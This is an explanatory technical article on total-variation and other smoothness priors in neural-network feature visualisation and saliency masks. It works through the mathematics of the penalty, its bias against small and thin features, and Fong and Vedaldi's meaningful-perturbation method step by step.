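# Total-variation penalties in feature visualisation and saliency masks

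## Why recovered images and saliency masks need a constraint

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and computes a score for each of a fixed list of categories, such as "goose" or "coffee cup". Most classifiers in this literature are convolutional neural networks, which are stacks of layers that each slide small filters over the output of the layer before. Each number a layer computes is the activation of one unit, and the units that share a filter form a channel. Training adjusts the weights in the filters, often tens of millions of them, until the scores agree with human labels on a large collection of photographs. The usual collection is ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million training pictures in 1,000 categories.

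Nobody writes down the rules a neural network learns, and its weights are very hard to read directly, so some researchers try to explain the network with pictures. In feature visualisation, they optimise an input image so that it strongly activates a chosen part of the network or reproduces a given internal representation. A saliency mask is a map over an existing photograph, optimised to show which regions a prediction depends on. Without a constraint, both methods tend to produce something close to coloured static. The common remedy is a smoothness prior, which favours patterns that vary slowly across the image. One of the best known is the total-variation (TV) penalty, which penalises differences between neighbouring pixels. It makes the pictures easier to look at, but it is much harder to establish whether it also makes them more accurate.

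### Searching with the gradient

During training, the back-propagation algorithm computes how much the error would change if each weight changed slightly, and each weight is then moved in the direction that lowers the error. With the weights held fixed, the same algorithm can compute the gradient of a chosen output with respect to the input image. This gradient has one number per pixel and colour, which gives the rate at which the output changes as that value changes.

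Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, put this gradient to two uses. For a given photograph they computed it once and displayed its size at every pixel as a map. Close to the photograph, the class score is roughly a weighted sum of the pixels with the gradient as the weights, so the pixels with the largest entries are those that need to change least to move the score most. To picture a whole class, they started from a blank image and took many small steps uphill. This is activation maximisation:

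$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; a(x) - \lambda \lVert x \rVert_2^2$$

Here $a(x)$ is a class score or the activation of a unit or channel, and the second term penalises extreme pixel values. For classes, Simonyan and colleagues maximised the raw score rather than the probability, because lowering the scores of other classes also raises the probability.

Inversion starts from a reference photograph $x_0$. The network turns it into a representation $\Phi(x_0)$, the list of activations at some layer, and the search looks for an image whose representation matches. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, minimise

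$$\frac{\lVert \Phi(x) - \Phi(x_0) \rVert^2}{\lVert \Phi(x_0) \rVert^2} + R(x)$$

where $R(x)$ is a cost on images that look unnatural. Differences between the result and the original photograph point to information that the layer threw away.

With a saliency mask, the photograph stays as it is and the search runs over the mask $m$, which has a value from 0 to 1 at each pixel. A value of 1 keeps the pixel; a value of 0 replaces it with a blur, a flat colour or random noise. Write $P(x_0; m)$ for the photograph after this treatment and $f_c$ for the score of class $c$. The deletion game of Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, is then

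$$m^* = \arg\min_m \; \lambda \lVert 1 - m \rVert_1 + f_c(P(x_0; m))$$

The first term measures how much of the picture the mask removes, so the minimum is a small region whose removal destroys the prediction. In the preservation game, the goal is to find the smallest region that is enough to keep the prediction. The objective Fong and Vedaldi used in practice has further terms, including a TV penalty. They objected to plain gradient maps because a linear classifier's gradient is the same list of weights for every photograph, so it cannot show what mattered in a particular one. The problem is smaller in deep networks but remains, and they think it partly explains why gradient maps look so diffuse. Their own method still follows gradients, over about 300 steps, so any flaws in those gradients affect it too.

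### Where the noise comes from

In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) describe the result of unconstrained optimisation as a kind of optical illusion for neural networks, full of nonsensical high-frequency patterns (ones that change from one pixel to the next) to which the network responds strongly. Carefully tuning the step size did not remove these patterns. Masks can have similar artefacts. In one of Fong and Vedaldi's examples, the mask should have deleted a pole but left it in place and added sharp shapes to the sky. The problem persists in newer models. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that naive optimisation often still produces such artefacts. In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026) found them in an image generator, where every run in their tests collapsed into noise unless it started from an already plausible picture.

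A constraint is needed partly because the networks are trained only on photographs. Almost all possible arrangements of pixel values are static that no camera would record, and training doesn't determine how the network should respond to them. Mahendran and Vedaldi call such networks "unspecified" outside the domain of natural images. If an optimiser can change any pixel, nothing keeps its images inside that domain.

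Many inputs also give the same response. A good classifier ignores lighting, position and much else, so the information about them is gone by the last layer. Mahendran and Vedaldi recovered four different images from the same list of 1,000 final scores. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. If the output has 1,000, there are at least 149,528 independent directions in which a very small change to the image leaves all the scores unchanged, to a first approximation. An inversion that only tries to match the scores therefore does not penalise noise in those directions.

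The gradient also has fine patterns of its own. Convolutional networks shrink the image as it passes through the layers, either by pooling (keeping one value per small window) or by striding (moving the filter two or more pixels at a time). Max-pooling keeps the largest value in each window, so the backward pass sends the window's whole gradient to the position that held the maximum and zero to its neighbours, which leaves isolated spikes. Striding also makes the gradient uneven, because a filter three pixels wide that moves two pixels at a time covers every second pixel twice and the ones between only once. Olah and colleagues show the resulting checkerboards.

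In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) measured the effect in ResNet50, a standard convolutional classifier. The high-frequency content of the gradient jumped at each max-pooling step between blocks of layers. An untrained ResNet50 showed a similar trend, and replacing max-pooling with average-pooling clearly changed the result. This is strong evidence that some of the noise is unrelated to what the network learned. Muzellec and colleagues also removed the high frequencies from the gradient and found that it still predicted the effect of small changes to the image almost as well as before. They concluded that the discarded part was uninformative. This seems too quick, because the result depends on which small changes one tries. If a change lines up with the high-frequency part of the gradient, predicting its effect requires the part they discarded.

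Other explanations may also hold. In *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015) found that, among the edge filters in a network's first layer, the five with the lowest frequencies had an average activation of 90, against 5.4 for the five with the highest. To use both, the next layer probably needs larger weights on the weak high-frequency signals, and those weights also multiply the gradient during backpropagation. They call this hypothesis tentative. In *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025) prove more generally that taking a gradient amplifies the fast-varying components of a function relative to the slow ones. Their frequencies describe how quickly the output varies as a single pixel's value changes, not how quickly a picture varies across its width. The theorem therefore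 helps explain why gradient maps are scattered and jumpy, but it does not predict checkerboards.

### Adversarial perturbations

The same search can start from a photograph. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported that an imperceptible change to a test image could alter a network's prediction arbitrarily. Many of the changed images also misled other networks, even some trained on different pictures. The changed image is called an adversarial example, and the change itself is called an adversarial perturbation.

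Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, show that simple addition can account for this. If a score is a weighted sum of $n$ pixel values, with weights of average size $m$, then moving every value by a tiny amount $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the score increases it by $\epsilon m n$. This increase grows with the size of the image, even though no value moves by more than $\epsilon$. For the 150,528 values above, a step of 1/255 each (the smallest an ordinary image file can record) raises the score by about 590 times the average weight size. Random steps of the same size mostly cancel, and with weights of similar size they would typically shift the score by about 1.5 times the average weight size.

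Goodfellow and colleagues argue that deep networks, though not linear, are linear enough for the effects of tiny changes to many pixels to add up. A single step along the sign of the gradient misled the networks they tested, and one misclassified 89.4% of the altered handwritten digits. Activation maximisation climbs the same gradient for many steps, so without a constraint it can accumulate the same tiny effects.

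### Two purposes of a prior

A constraint can make the image readable, and it can keep the search among inputs the network normally receives. Papers often mention both purposes together. *SALVE* (2025), for instance, adds a TV penalty and a penalty on large pixel values to help ensure that the image is "visually coherent, rather than adversarial or noisy". Coherence helps the viewer, who cannot interpret noise even when it is the correct answer. Excluding adversarial patterns serves the second purpose, keeping the search close to the network's normal inputs. Fong and Vedaldi want to describe a classifier under normal operating conditions, and they use "artefacts" to mean inputs that would occur with negligible probability in normal use. Mahendran and Vedaldi likewise want to restrict the search to natural images, but that set is hard to capture in an algorithm in practice, so they use simple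 penalties as a stand-in.

An optimised picture can resemble the real images that activate a feature and still push the feature above its normal range. One feature in Szokalski and Modrzejewski's image generator gave clean, consistent pictures of diagonal strokes, and the dataset images that activated it shared a diagonal composition. The optimised pictures drove the feature to between 7 and 8, and once to 10.6, while the highest value Szokalski and Modrzejewski observed in normal operation was 3 to 4. These high activations don't make the pictures artefacts, because the search was for high activation, but the pictures are not typical of the feature's normal operation.

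Favouring smoothness can also make an image less natural, because natural images are full of sharp edges. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) objects that penalties on high frequencies suppress these edges along with the noise. Olah and colleagues point out that a stronger prior, learned from real photographs, gives the most realistic pictures but may make it unclear what came from the network and what from the prior.

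### Faithfulness and the central difficulty

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation shows what the network's output depends on. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation looks to a person. They argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspecting an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. They were writing about language systems, but the argument also applies to images. They also propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, since every explanation simplifies and someone can always find a case where it fails. Fong and Vedaldi had earlier proposed measuring faithfulness by treating the explanation as a rule that predicts the network's responses and counting how often the rule is wrong.

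By this standard, a noisy picture may be a good one. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a weighted sum passed through a simple curve, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6%. The most damaging perturbation for such a model is the sign of each of its weights. Printed as an image, this pattern looks unrelated to 3s and 7s, but adding it to the digits raised the error rate to 99%. The pattern shows exactly whether brightening each pixel raises or lowers the score. Smoothing might make it look more like a pen stroke, but would also make it a worse description of the model.

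A deep network, unlike a simple weighted sum, has no single set of weights to check a fine-grained pattern against, so the pattern is ambiguous. It may be an artefact, which changes the output when optimised for but would almost never occur in natural inputs. It may also be real evidence that the network uses on ordinary photographs. *Beyond Compression* (2026) cites earlier findings that image classifiers often rely heavily on texture and can be sensitive to high-frequency patterns that people barely notice. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) describes the hypothesis that adversarial examples exist because networks pick up features that are highly predictive on the training set but brittle and incomprehensible to humans, and notes that there is no consensus on the cause. A pattern is evidence, not an artefact, if it occurs in natural inputs and affects the output there. A smoothness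 prior depends only on the pattern's appearance, which is not enough to tell the two apart.

Theory can establish which patterns a penalty suppresses, whatever the network. Experiments that change the prior but keep the network fixed show how much of a picture comes from the prior. Deletion and insertion tests remove or restore the pixels that an explanation ranks highest and record whether the output changes, though the edited images are themselves unusual inputs. When researchers have planted the pattern that a network uses, they can compare an explanation with a known answer, at least for patterns of that kind. Studies with human participants measure how readable and useful the pictures are, but Jacovi and Goldberg argue that this does not establish whether they are faithful.

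## Theory: what the total-variation penalty rewards and suppresses

The total-variation penalty comes from image denoising. Rudin, Fatemi and Osher (1992), in *Nonlinear total variation based noise removal algorithms*, set out to remove noise from photographs without blurring the outlines of objects. Among all images whose distance from the noisy photograph matched the known strength of the noise, they looked for the one with the least total variation. They also gave an equivalent form that drops the constraint and adds two costs together:

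$$\min_u \; \lambda\,\mathrm{TV}(u) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j}(u_{ij}-g_{ij})^2$$

Here $g$ is the noisy picture, $u$ is the cleaned one, and the weight $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between smoothing $u$ and matching it to $g$.

Older methods penalised the square of the rate at which brightness changes across the picture. Chambolle, Caselles and colleagues (2009), in *An introduction to Total Variation for Image Analysis*, show why this fails at edges. On a continuous domain, the squared penalty is infinite if the brightness jumps across a line, so every outline comes out as a slope. They then apply total variation to a line of length 1 on which the brightness jumps from 0 to 1 at the midpoint. In the notation above, if $\lambda$ is below 1/4, the solution jumps at the same point, from $2\lambda$ to $1-2\lambda$, so the edge loses some height but stays sharp. If $\lambda$ is larger, the whole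 line becomes a uniform grey.

### The formula and its exponent

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, brought the penalty to neural networks and added an exponent $\beta$. Write $d_1$ for the difference in brightness between a pixel and its right-hand neighbour, and $d_2$ for the difference between it and the pixel below. The penalty is then

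$$R_\beta = \sum_{\text{pixels}} \left(d_1^2 + d_2^2\right)^{\beta/2}$$

For colour pictures they add up the cost of each colour channel. With $\beta = 1$, each term is the size of the local brightness gradient, and the sum is total variation in the strict sense. This version is isotropic: on a fine enough grid, an edge costs about the same in every direction. Many programs use a simpler version that treats the two axes separately:

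$$\sum_{\text{pixels}} \left(|d_1|^\beta + |d_2|^\beta\right)$$

The two versions are identical at $\beta = 2$. At $\beta = 1$, the per-axis version penalises a diagonal edge about 41% more than a horizontal edge of the same length. *Recent Developments in Total Variation Image Restoration* (Chan, Esedoglu and colleagues, 2004) reports that, in denoising, the isotropic penalty preserves the outline of a disc, while the per-axis penalty preserves the outline of a square aligned with the axes. A blocky outline in an optimised picture can therefore come from the per-axis penalty.

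The weight on the penalty is hard to interpret without knowing how the penalty is scaled. In their later paper, Mahendran and Vedaldi divide the sum by the number of pixels and by a typical brightness gradient raised to the power $\beta$, so that a reasonable picture has a penalty of around 1. Without this normalisation, they had to retune the weight for each kind of representation.

A ramp shows what the exponent does. Suppose the brightness rises by 1 along a row of pixels in $n$ equal steps. Each difference is $1/n$, so the total cost is

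$$n \times (1/n)^\beta = n^{1-\beta}$$

A single sharp jump ($n = 1$) has a penalty of 1 at any exponent. If the rise takes four steps, the penalty is 1 at $\beta = 1$, 0.25 at $\beta = 2$ and 0.0625 at $\beta = 3$. True total variation ($\beta = 1$) therefore penalises sharp and blurred edges equally. At $\beta = 3$, the value Fong and Vedaldi used for their saliency masks, the sharp edge's penalty is 16 times that of the blurred one. Below $\beta = 1$, the blurred edge has the larger penalty, which is 2 for the four-step ramp at $\beta = 0.5$. Mahendran and Vedaldi note that exponents below 1 often match the brightness gradients of natural images better.

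### Perimeter times height

In two dimensions, the cost at $\beta = 1$ has a simple geometric meaning, which mathematicians know as the coarea formula:

$$\mathrm{TV}(u) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \mathrm{Perimeter}(\{u > s\})\, ds$$

At each brightness level $s$, the region of the picture brighter than $s$ has an outline with some length. The total variation is the sum of these lengths over all levels. A flat patch of brightness $h$ and perimeter $P$ on a black background therefore has total variation $hP$, whatever its area.

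The total-variation penalty is much lower for compact patches than for scattered ones. Under the per-axis formula, 100 white pixels arranged as a 10-by-10 square on black have a perimeter of 40 and a penalty of 40. If the same 100 pixels are scattered so that none touch, each has a perimeter of 4 and the total penalty is 400. A fine checkerboard has close to the highest penalty possible.

Denoising with this penalty also tends to produce areas of exactly constant brightness. Ring (2000) proved in *Structural Properties of Solutions to Total Variation Regularization Problems* that, under a condition on the data, the one-dimensional solution is constant almost everywhere, and obtained a weaker result for two dimensions. For example, if brightness increases to the right but noise makes one pixel brighter than its right-hand neighbour, the penalty pulls the two together until they are equal,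 which leaves a step in the slope. Chan and colleagues call this staircasing and describe the result as blocky.

Chambolle and colleagues also prove that if the input has bounded brightness and finite total variation, the denoised image has no jumps that were not already in the input. This doesn't carry over to feature visualisation, because the proof relies on a squared error measured against an existing picture, and activation maximisation has no such picture. We therefore can't use the theorem to infer that a sharp boundary in a visualisation reflects something in the network.

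### The spikes at $\beta = 1$

When Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted an early layer of a network with $\beta = 1$, the recovered image contained isolated dots, which they called spikes. They attributed the spikes to subsampling, including max-pooling. A network that samples its input sparsely constrains the brightness tightly at some positions and only loosely at the pixels between them.

They explain that total variation along any path between two sampled positions depends only on how much the brightness changes overall, so it penalises a sudden change no more than a gradual one. Across a whole image, however, the penalty for a given change is smallest where the contours are shortest. If only one point needs to be bright, the penalty is therefore lowest when everything else stays at the background level and the whole change happens close around that point.

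A small calculation makes this concrete. Suppose the network needs one pixel to have the value 1, the background is 0, and the four pixels next to the bright one are free to take some value $a$. Each of these four borders the bright pixel and three background pixels. The per-axis cost is then

$$4(1-a)^\beta + 12a^\beta$$

At $\beta = 1$ the penalty is $4 + 8a$, which is lowest at $a = 0$, an isolated spike. At $\beta = 2$ it is lowest at $a = 0.25$, where it is 3 rather than 4, so the dot spreads into its neighbours. Even at $\beta = 1.5$ the minimum is at $a = 0.1$. This agrees with Mahendran and Vedaldi's results, in which the spikes were gone at both 1.5 and 2, though the images were blurrier than at 1.

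The choice of exponent is therefore a compromise. Exponents below 1 describe photographs better but make the spikes worse, and the exponent that removes the spikes also blurs edges. Mahendran and Vedaldi used $\beta = 2$ for most of their experiments in both papers. In a footnote to the later paper, they note that what they had earlier called the TV norm is a quadratic norm at this exponent. The results above about perimeters and flat patches hold for $\beta = 1$, so they do not describe most of the images in the two papers.

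### At $\beta = 2$ the penalty is a frequency filter

The quadratic version is easiest to understand by splitting a row of pixels into waves. If a wave repeats every $p$ pixels, the differences between neighbouring pixels form another wave with the same period, whose height is $2\sin(\pi/p)$ times that of the original. Squaring gives the cost per pixel:

$$4\sin^2(\pi/p) \times \text{(mean square of the wave)}$$

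The factor is 4 for the finest wave, which alternates from one pixel to the next ($p = 2$), and about 0.038 for a wave with a period of 32 pixels. At equal mean square, the penalty on the finest wave is therefore about 104 times as large. The penalties on waves with different periods add, so the penalty on a whole row is a weighted sum of its frequency content. In two dimensions the horizontal and vertical factors also add, and a one-pixel checkerboard, with a factor of 8, has the highest penalty of any pattern with the same mean square.

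In denoising, this acts as a filter. With $\lambda = 1$ and half the quadratic penalty in place of TV, the solution divides the alternating wave by 5 and the 32-pixel wave by only 1.04. No finite weight removes a wave completely.

True total variation, with $\beta = 1$, penalises the same alternating wave only about 11 times as much as the 32-pixel wave, and the total penalty is no longer the sum of the penalties on each frequency. A sharp edge contains waves of every frequency, many of them fine, yet it receives the same penalty as a gradual ramp of equal height.

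Mahendran and Vedaldi give a reason to suppress high frequencies. They describe the adversarial changes that Szegedy and colleagues found as high-frequency structured noise, which is very unlikely to occur in natural images. If they are right, a penalty on high frequencies should steer the search away from this noise. But the penalty suppresses fur or fabric just as much if it has the same frequency content.

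### The bias against small features

Total variation can remove a feature entirely because of its size. Take a white disc of height 1 and radius $R$ on a black background, and denoise it with the objective at the start of this section. Suppose the result is a disc with the same outline and a lower height $h$. Its perimeter is $2\pi R$ and its area is $\pi R^2$, so the total cost is

$$2\pi R\,\lambda h + \tfrac{1}{2}\pi R^2(1-h)^2$$

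Setting the derivative with respect to $h$ to zero gives

$$h = 1 - \frac{2\lambda}{R}$$

If $R$ is below $2\lambda$, the formula gives a negative height, and the best solution is a black image. Chambolle and colleagues prove that no other shape does better, using the fact that a circle has the shortest perimeter for its area. With $\lambda = 2$ pixels, a disc of radius 40 keeps 90% of its height and a disc of radius 8 keeps half. A disc of radius 4 or less vanishes, even though the discs were equally bright and the input had no noise.

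The penalty lowers features somewhat at any weight. Chan and colleagues explain that lowering a feature by a small amount $\delta$ reduces the penalty in proportion to $\delta$ but increases the squared error only in proportion to $\delta^2$, so for small enough $\delta$ the penalty falls by more than the error rises.

The penalty also suppresses thin features. A long stripe of width $w$ has about $2/w$ units of perimeter for each unit of area, so its height falls to about $1 - 2\lambda/w$. With $\lambda = 2$, a line 4 pixels wide disappears however long it is. The isotropic penalty rounds off corners, because cutting a small corner from a rectangle reduces the penalty by more than it increases the squared error. Chan and colleagues report a theorem that only convex shapes with smooth, gently curved boundaries keep their outline exactly. They also list texture, which is both small and intricate,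 among the things the method cannot preserve.

The weight can therefore serve as a size threshold. *Scale recognition, regularization parameter selection, and Meyer's G norm in total variation* (Strong, Aujol and Chan) describes an automatic way to find the smallest weight that removes every feature below a size the user chooses. This is useful if the user already knows that nothing small matters. But a user who is trying to find out what a network depends on would be assuming in advance that it doesn't depend on anything below that size.

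A network's response is not a squared error, so the disc formula does not transfer directly. The bias does, at least in a simplified case. Suppose a saliency mask selects a region $E$, and each pixel in it contributes a fixed amount $v$ to the score regardless of the others. The best region then minimises

$$\lambda\,\mathrm{Perimeter}(E) - \sum_{\text{pixels in } E} v$$

Chambolle and colleagues analyse this problem in general form. If $\lambda = 0$, the solution is every pixel with a positive contribution. As $\lambda$ grows, the region's outline becomes smoother and follows the contributions less closely. They also prove that letting the mask take values between 0 and 1 does not lower the minimum, so in this case, at $\beta = 1$, a hard-edged mask can do as well as any soft one.

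If the 100 pixels from the earlier example form a square, the mask should include them when $100v$ exceeds $40\lambda$, so each pixel must contribute more than $0.4\lambda$. If they are scattered, each must contribute more than $4\lambda$, which is ten times as much. The mask can therefore leave out scattered pixels even when their total effect on the network is the same as that of a square it includes. In a real network the contributions do not simply add up, so this calculation shows only the direction of the bias, not its size.

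### The penalty as a prior on images

The word "prior" comes from Bayesian statistics, and Chambolle and colleagues derive the denoising objective that way. Suppose clean images occur with a probability density proportional to $e^{-p(u)}$, and a camera adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. By Bayes' rule, the most probable clean image given the noisy photograph $g$ is the one that minimises

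$$p(u) + \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{i,j}(u_{ij}-g_{ij})^2$$

If $p(u)$ is $\mu$ times the total variation, this is the denoising objective with $\lambda = \mu\sigma^2$. The weight $\lambda$ should therefore be larger for a noisier camera.

On this reading, the exponent corresponds to an assumption about how brightness differences are distributed. With $\beta = 1$, the probability of a difference $d$ falls off as $e^{-|d|}$, and with $\beta = 2$, it falls off as $e^{-d^2/2}$. Both formulas are loose, because the differences in a real picture are not independent. Under the first, a difference of 10 units is about 22,000 times less probable than no difference. Under the second, it is about $5 \times 10^{21}$ times less probable, so an image with sharp outlines should practically never occur.

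Even $\beta = 1$ describes photographs only roughly. In *Total Deep Variation for Linear Inverse Problems*, Kobler, Kunisch and colleagues (2020) write that this penalty assumes images consist of constant pieces, with brightness changes in only a few places. They also write that hand-made penalties capture only part of the complexity of natural images, and that methods learned from data now largely outperform them at restoring pictures.

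The most probable image can also be very untypical, as Chambolle and colleagues warn. They illustrate this with a distribution over the numbers from 0 to 1 whose density peaks sharply at 0.05, although 90% of the probability lies above 0.1. Similarly, an image drawn at random from the total-variation prior would almost never have two neighbouring pixels with exactly the same value, but the most probable image given a photograph usually has large flat areas. These areas result from choosing the single most probable image, rather than being typical of the prior.

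For feature visualisation the Bayesian argument is weaker still, because a class score is not a measurement with a known error, so the theory offers no way to calculate the penalty's weight. Mahendran and Vedaldi acknowledge that they could have tuned the weight on the reconstruction error, but they preferred to judge by eye because the method "should yield images that are visually meaningful". That is a sensible way to get readable pictures, but it gives up the statistical justification for the result.

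### Smoothing the update instead of the image

A penalty is only one way to make the search favour smooth patterns. Baust, Ludwig and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Regularization to Visualize Convolutional Neural Networks*, show that several common methods are variants of a single update rule:

$$u \leftarrow K_e * \left(u - \tau\, K_f * \nabla D\right)$$

Here $D$ is the part of the objective that depends on the network, $\nabla D$ is its gradient with respect to the image, $\tau$ is the step size, and $*$ means applying a smoothing filter. The filter $K_f$ smooths the update before the search applies it, and $K_e$ smooths the whole image afterwards. If $K_e$ is a Gaussian blur and $K_f$ does nothing, the rule amounts to a quadratic penalty on the brightness gradient. Blurring the image between steps is therefore nearly the same method as adding a penalty with $\beta = 2$, although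 papers often present them as alternatives.

True total variation is harder to optimise. Its gradient is

$$-\mathrm{div}\left(\frac{\nabla u}{\lVert\nabla u\rVert}\right)$$

where $\nabla u$ is the brightness gradient and div measures how much the arrows of this scaled gradient spread out from a point. Where the picture is flat, the denominator is zero and the expression is undefined, and flat areas are just what the penalty tends to create. Programs have to add a small constant to the denominator or use a more elaborate algorithm.

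Baust and colleagues propose Sobolev gradients as a replacement. An ordinary gradient step moves the image in the direction that improves the objective fastest for a given total change in the pixels. With a Sobolev gradient, the measure of change also includes the differences between neighbouring pixels' changes, with a weight $\gamma$. The fastest direction under this measure is a smoothed version of the ordinary gradient:

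$$(I - \gamma\Delta)^{-1}\nabla D$$

Here $I$ leaves the picture unchanged and $\Delta$ is the Laplacian, which compares each pixel with the average of its neighbours. Along a row of pixels, this filter divides a wave of period $p$ by $1 + 4\gamma\sin^2(\pi/p)$, the same formula as for quadratic denoising. With $\gamma = 1$, it divides the alternating wave by 5. A Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of one pixel divides that wave by about 70, so Sobolev filtering leaves more fine detail, although the blur is slightly gentler on the 32-pixel wave.

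Where the filter acts matters more. If it smooths only the update, a scheme that Baust and colleagues call fluid, the objective stays the same. The filter weakens every wave by a finite factor, so the filtered update is zero only where the original gradient is zero, and the search can stop at exactly the same images as it could without the filter. Fine patterns grow more slowly but can still accumulate. Baust and colleagues ran activation maximisation on one standard network for 160 steps, and with a limit like this, the choice of when to stop becomes part of the prior.

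Smoothing the image is cumulative because each step blurs everything that earlier steps added. The squared widths of successive Gaussian blurs add, so after 100 steps with a one-pixel blur, the earliest changes have been blurred as much as by a single ten-pixel blur. Baust and colleagues give a width that grows in proportion to the number of steps, which overstates the blur. They also tested Sobolev filters on the image itself, alone and with a filtered update. In those versions, the method again imposes smoothness on the final picture.

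## Fong and Vedaldi's saliency mask, step by step

Fong and Vedaldi apply the smoothness prior to a mask over a photograph, not to the photograph itself, so the network still receives all the fine detail wherever the mask keeps a pixel. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) groups their method with 25 others that explain a model by simulating the removal of part of its input. These methods differ first in what they replace the removed part with, since a classifier needs a value at every pixel.

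### Removing part of a photograph

Fong and Vedaldi try a constant colour, random noise and a blur. As before, a mask value of 1 keeps a pixel and 0 removes it. With a constant colour, the treated photograph at pixel $u$ is

$$P(x_0; m)(u) = m(u)\,x_0(u) + (1 - m(u))\,\mu$$

where $\mu$ is an average colour. The noise version replaces $\mu$ with a random value drawn separately for each pixel. The blur version applies a Gaussian blur whose standard deviation at pixel $u$ is

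$$\sigma_0\,(1 - m(u)), \qquad \sigma_0 = 10 \text{ pixels}$$

The paper gives this width as $\sigma_0 m(u)$, which would blur the photograph most where the mask is 1. That contradicts the paper's other two formulas and its objective, so the version above reverses the mask's effect on the width.

Mask values between 0 and 1 have different effects in the three versions. At 0.5, the constant colour keeps every detail at half its contrast, while the blur is 5 pixels wide and removes fine detail entirely. Even at 0.9, the blur is one pixel wide and removes nearly all of a pattern that alternates from pixel to pixel. A blurring mask can therefore remove the finest texture from a region with a tenth of the sparsity penalty for removing the region completely.

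### Deletion and preservation

The first objective for the deletion game has only two terms, the sparsity penalty on the removed area and the class score. The preservation game reverses both:

$$m^* = \arg\min_m \; \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1 - f_c(P(x_0; m))$$

In the preservation game, the penalty is on the area the mask keeps, and a high score lowers the total. The two games can produce different masks for the same photograph. If it shows two dogs and either is enough for the network to recognise the breed, the preservation mask needs to keep only one, but the deletion mask has to remove both.

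In their *Supplementary Materials for "Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation"*, Fong and Vedaldi compare deletion and preservation masks by eye and prefer the deletion masks. They explain that a photograph always contains some evidence for the class, which a mask can delete. But if the original score is low, a preservation mask may be unable to raise it without introducing artefacts.

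Fong and Vedaldi minimise the softmax probability, which the network computes from the raw scores so that the probabilities of all classes add up to 1. A mask can therefore also lower it by creating evidence for another class, a problem that Simonyan and colleagues avoided by using raw scores. In some experiments, Fong and Vedaldi minimise the total probability of the top five classes. Shifting probability among those five doesn't lower the total, but a mask can still lower it by shifting probability to the other 995 classes.

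### Swirls on a cup and marks in the sky

Fong and Vedaldi show two masks that destroy a prediction without removing the object. In a photograph of an espresso, a mask made with all three kinds of removal contains structured swirls along the rim of the cup, and the probability of "espresso" falls from 0.9964 to 0.0000. In a photograph of a maypole, the mask mentioned earlier marks the sky instead of deleting the pole, and the probability of "maypole" falls from 0.9568 to 0.0000. They used only the constant colour for this second mask. They observe that a constant colour or noise can produce artefacts more easily than a blur, because both can create sharp contrasts.

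The text presents these masks as failures of objectives like the first one, which has no TV penalty, but both captions list a non-zero weight and an exponent for that penalty. The cup mask uses a tenth of the default weights on sparsity and smoothness, while the maypole mask uses the default weights and exponent. If the captions are right, the TV penalty at its default strength did not prevent the marks in the sky, and the later improvement must come partly from other changes, such as the switch to a blur. The penalty may even have made the pole harder to delete, because a mask that follows a long thin object has a lot of edge for its area.

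### The final objective

The full deletion objective is

$$\min_m \; \lambda_1 \lVert 1 - m \rVert_1 + \lambda_2 \sum_u \lVert \nabla m(u) \rVert_\beta^\beta + \mathbb{E}_\tau\!\left[ f_c\big(P(x_0(\cdot - \tau); M)\big) \right]$$

The middle term is the TV penalty, here applied to the two axes separately. The default weights are $\lambda_1 = 10^{-4}$ for sparsity and $\lambda_2 = 10^{-2}$ for smoothness, with $\beta = 3$.

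$M$ is an enlarged copy of $m$. For GoogLeNet, the convolutional classifier used in most of the experiments, the search adjusts only the 28 by 28 values of $m$. The program enlarges $m$ by a factor of eight in each direction, to the size of the photograph, and blurs the result with a standard deviation of 5 pixels. The enlargement and blur alone rule out most fine patterns. If $m$ had stripes one cell wide, alternating between 0 and 1, $M$ would vary only between about 0.4 and 0.6.

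The last term is the average score over small random shifts $\tau$ between the photograph and the mask. The main paper gives shifts of 0 to 3 pixels, while the supplement describes shifts in both directions along each axis. Either way, a mask cannot succeed if it depends on exact alignment with particular pixels.

### One optimisation

Suppose the photograph shows a flute, which GoogLeNet recognises with a probability of 0.9973. The program measures the flute probability for a fully blurred copy, then blurs discs of increasing radius at the centre of the photograph. The initial mask is the smallest disc that lowers the probability at least 99% of the way to that of the blurred copy. If no disc is large enough, the initial mask removes the whole picture. The program softens the edge of the disc so that the edge does not trigger an artefact, and reduces the mask to 28 by 28 values. Fong and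 Vedaldi also tried random and uniform starting masks, but found that the disc worked best.

The search then takes 300 steps. At each step the program enlarges, blurs and shifts the mask, uses it to blur the photograph, and runs the network. Back-propagation gives the rate at which the probability of "flute" changes with each of the 784 mask values. The sparsity penalty adds the same small push towards 1 for every value, while the TV penalty pulls neighbouring values together, much harder when they differ a lot. Adam, a form of gradient descent that scales the step for each value separately, combines these three effects into an update. At a learning rate of 0.1, a value can cross the range from 0 to 1 in about ten steps. The program clips any value that leaves this range.

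The disc already suppresses the prediction, so the search is mostly for parts of the disc that can be restored. A softmax probability close to zero has a gradient close to zero, so at first the two penalties largely determine how the mask changes. The network has more influence once the mask has restored enough of the flute for the probability to rise. In the published example, the finished mask reduces the probability to 0.0007.

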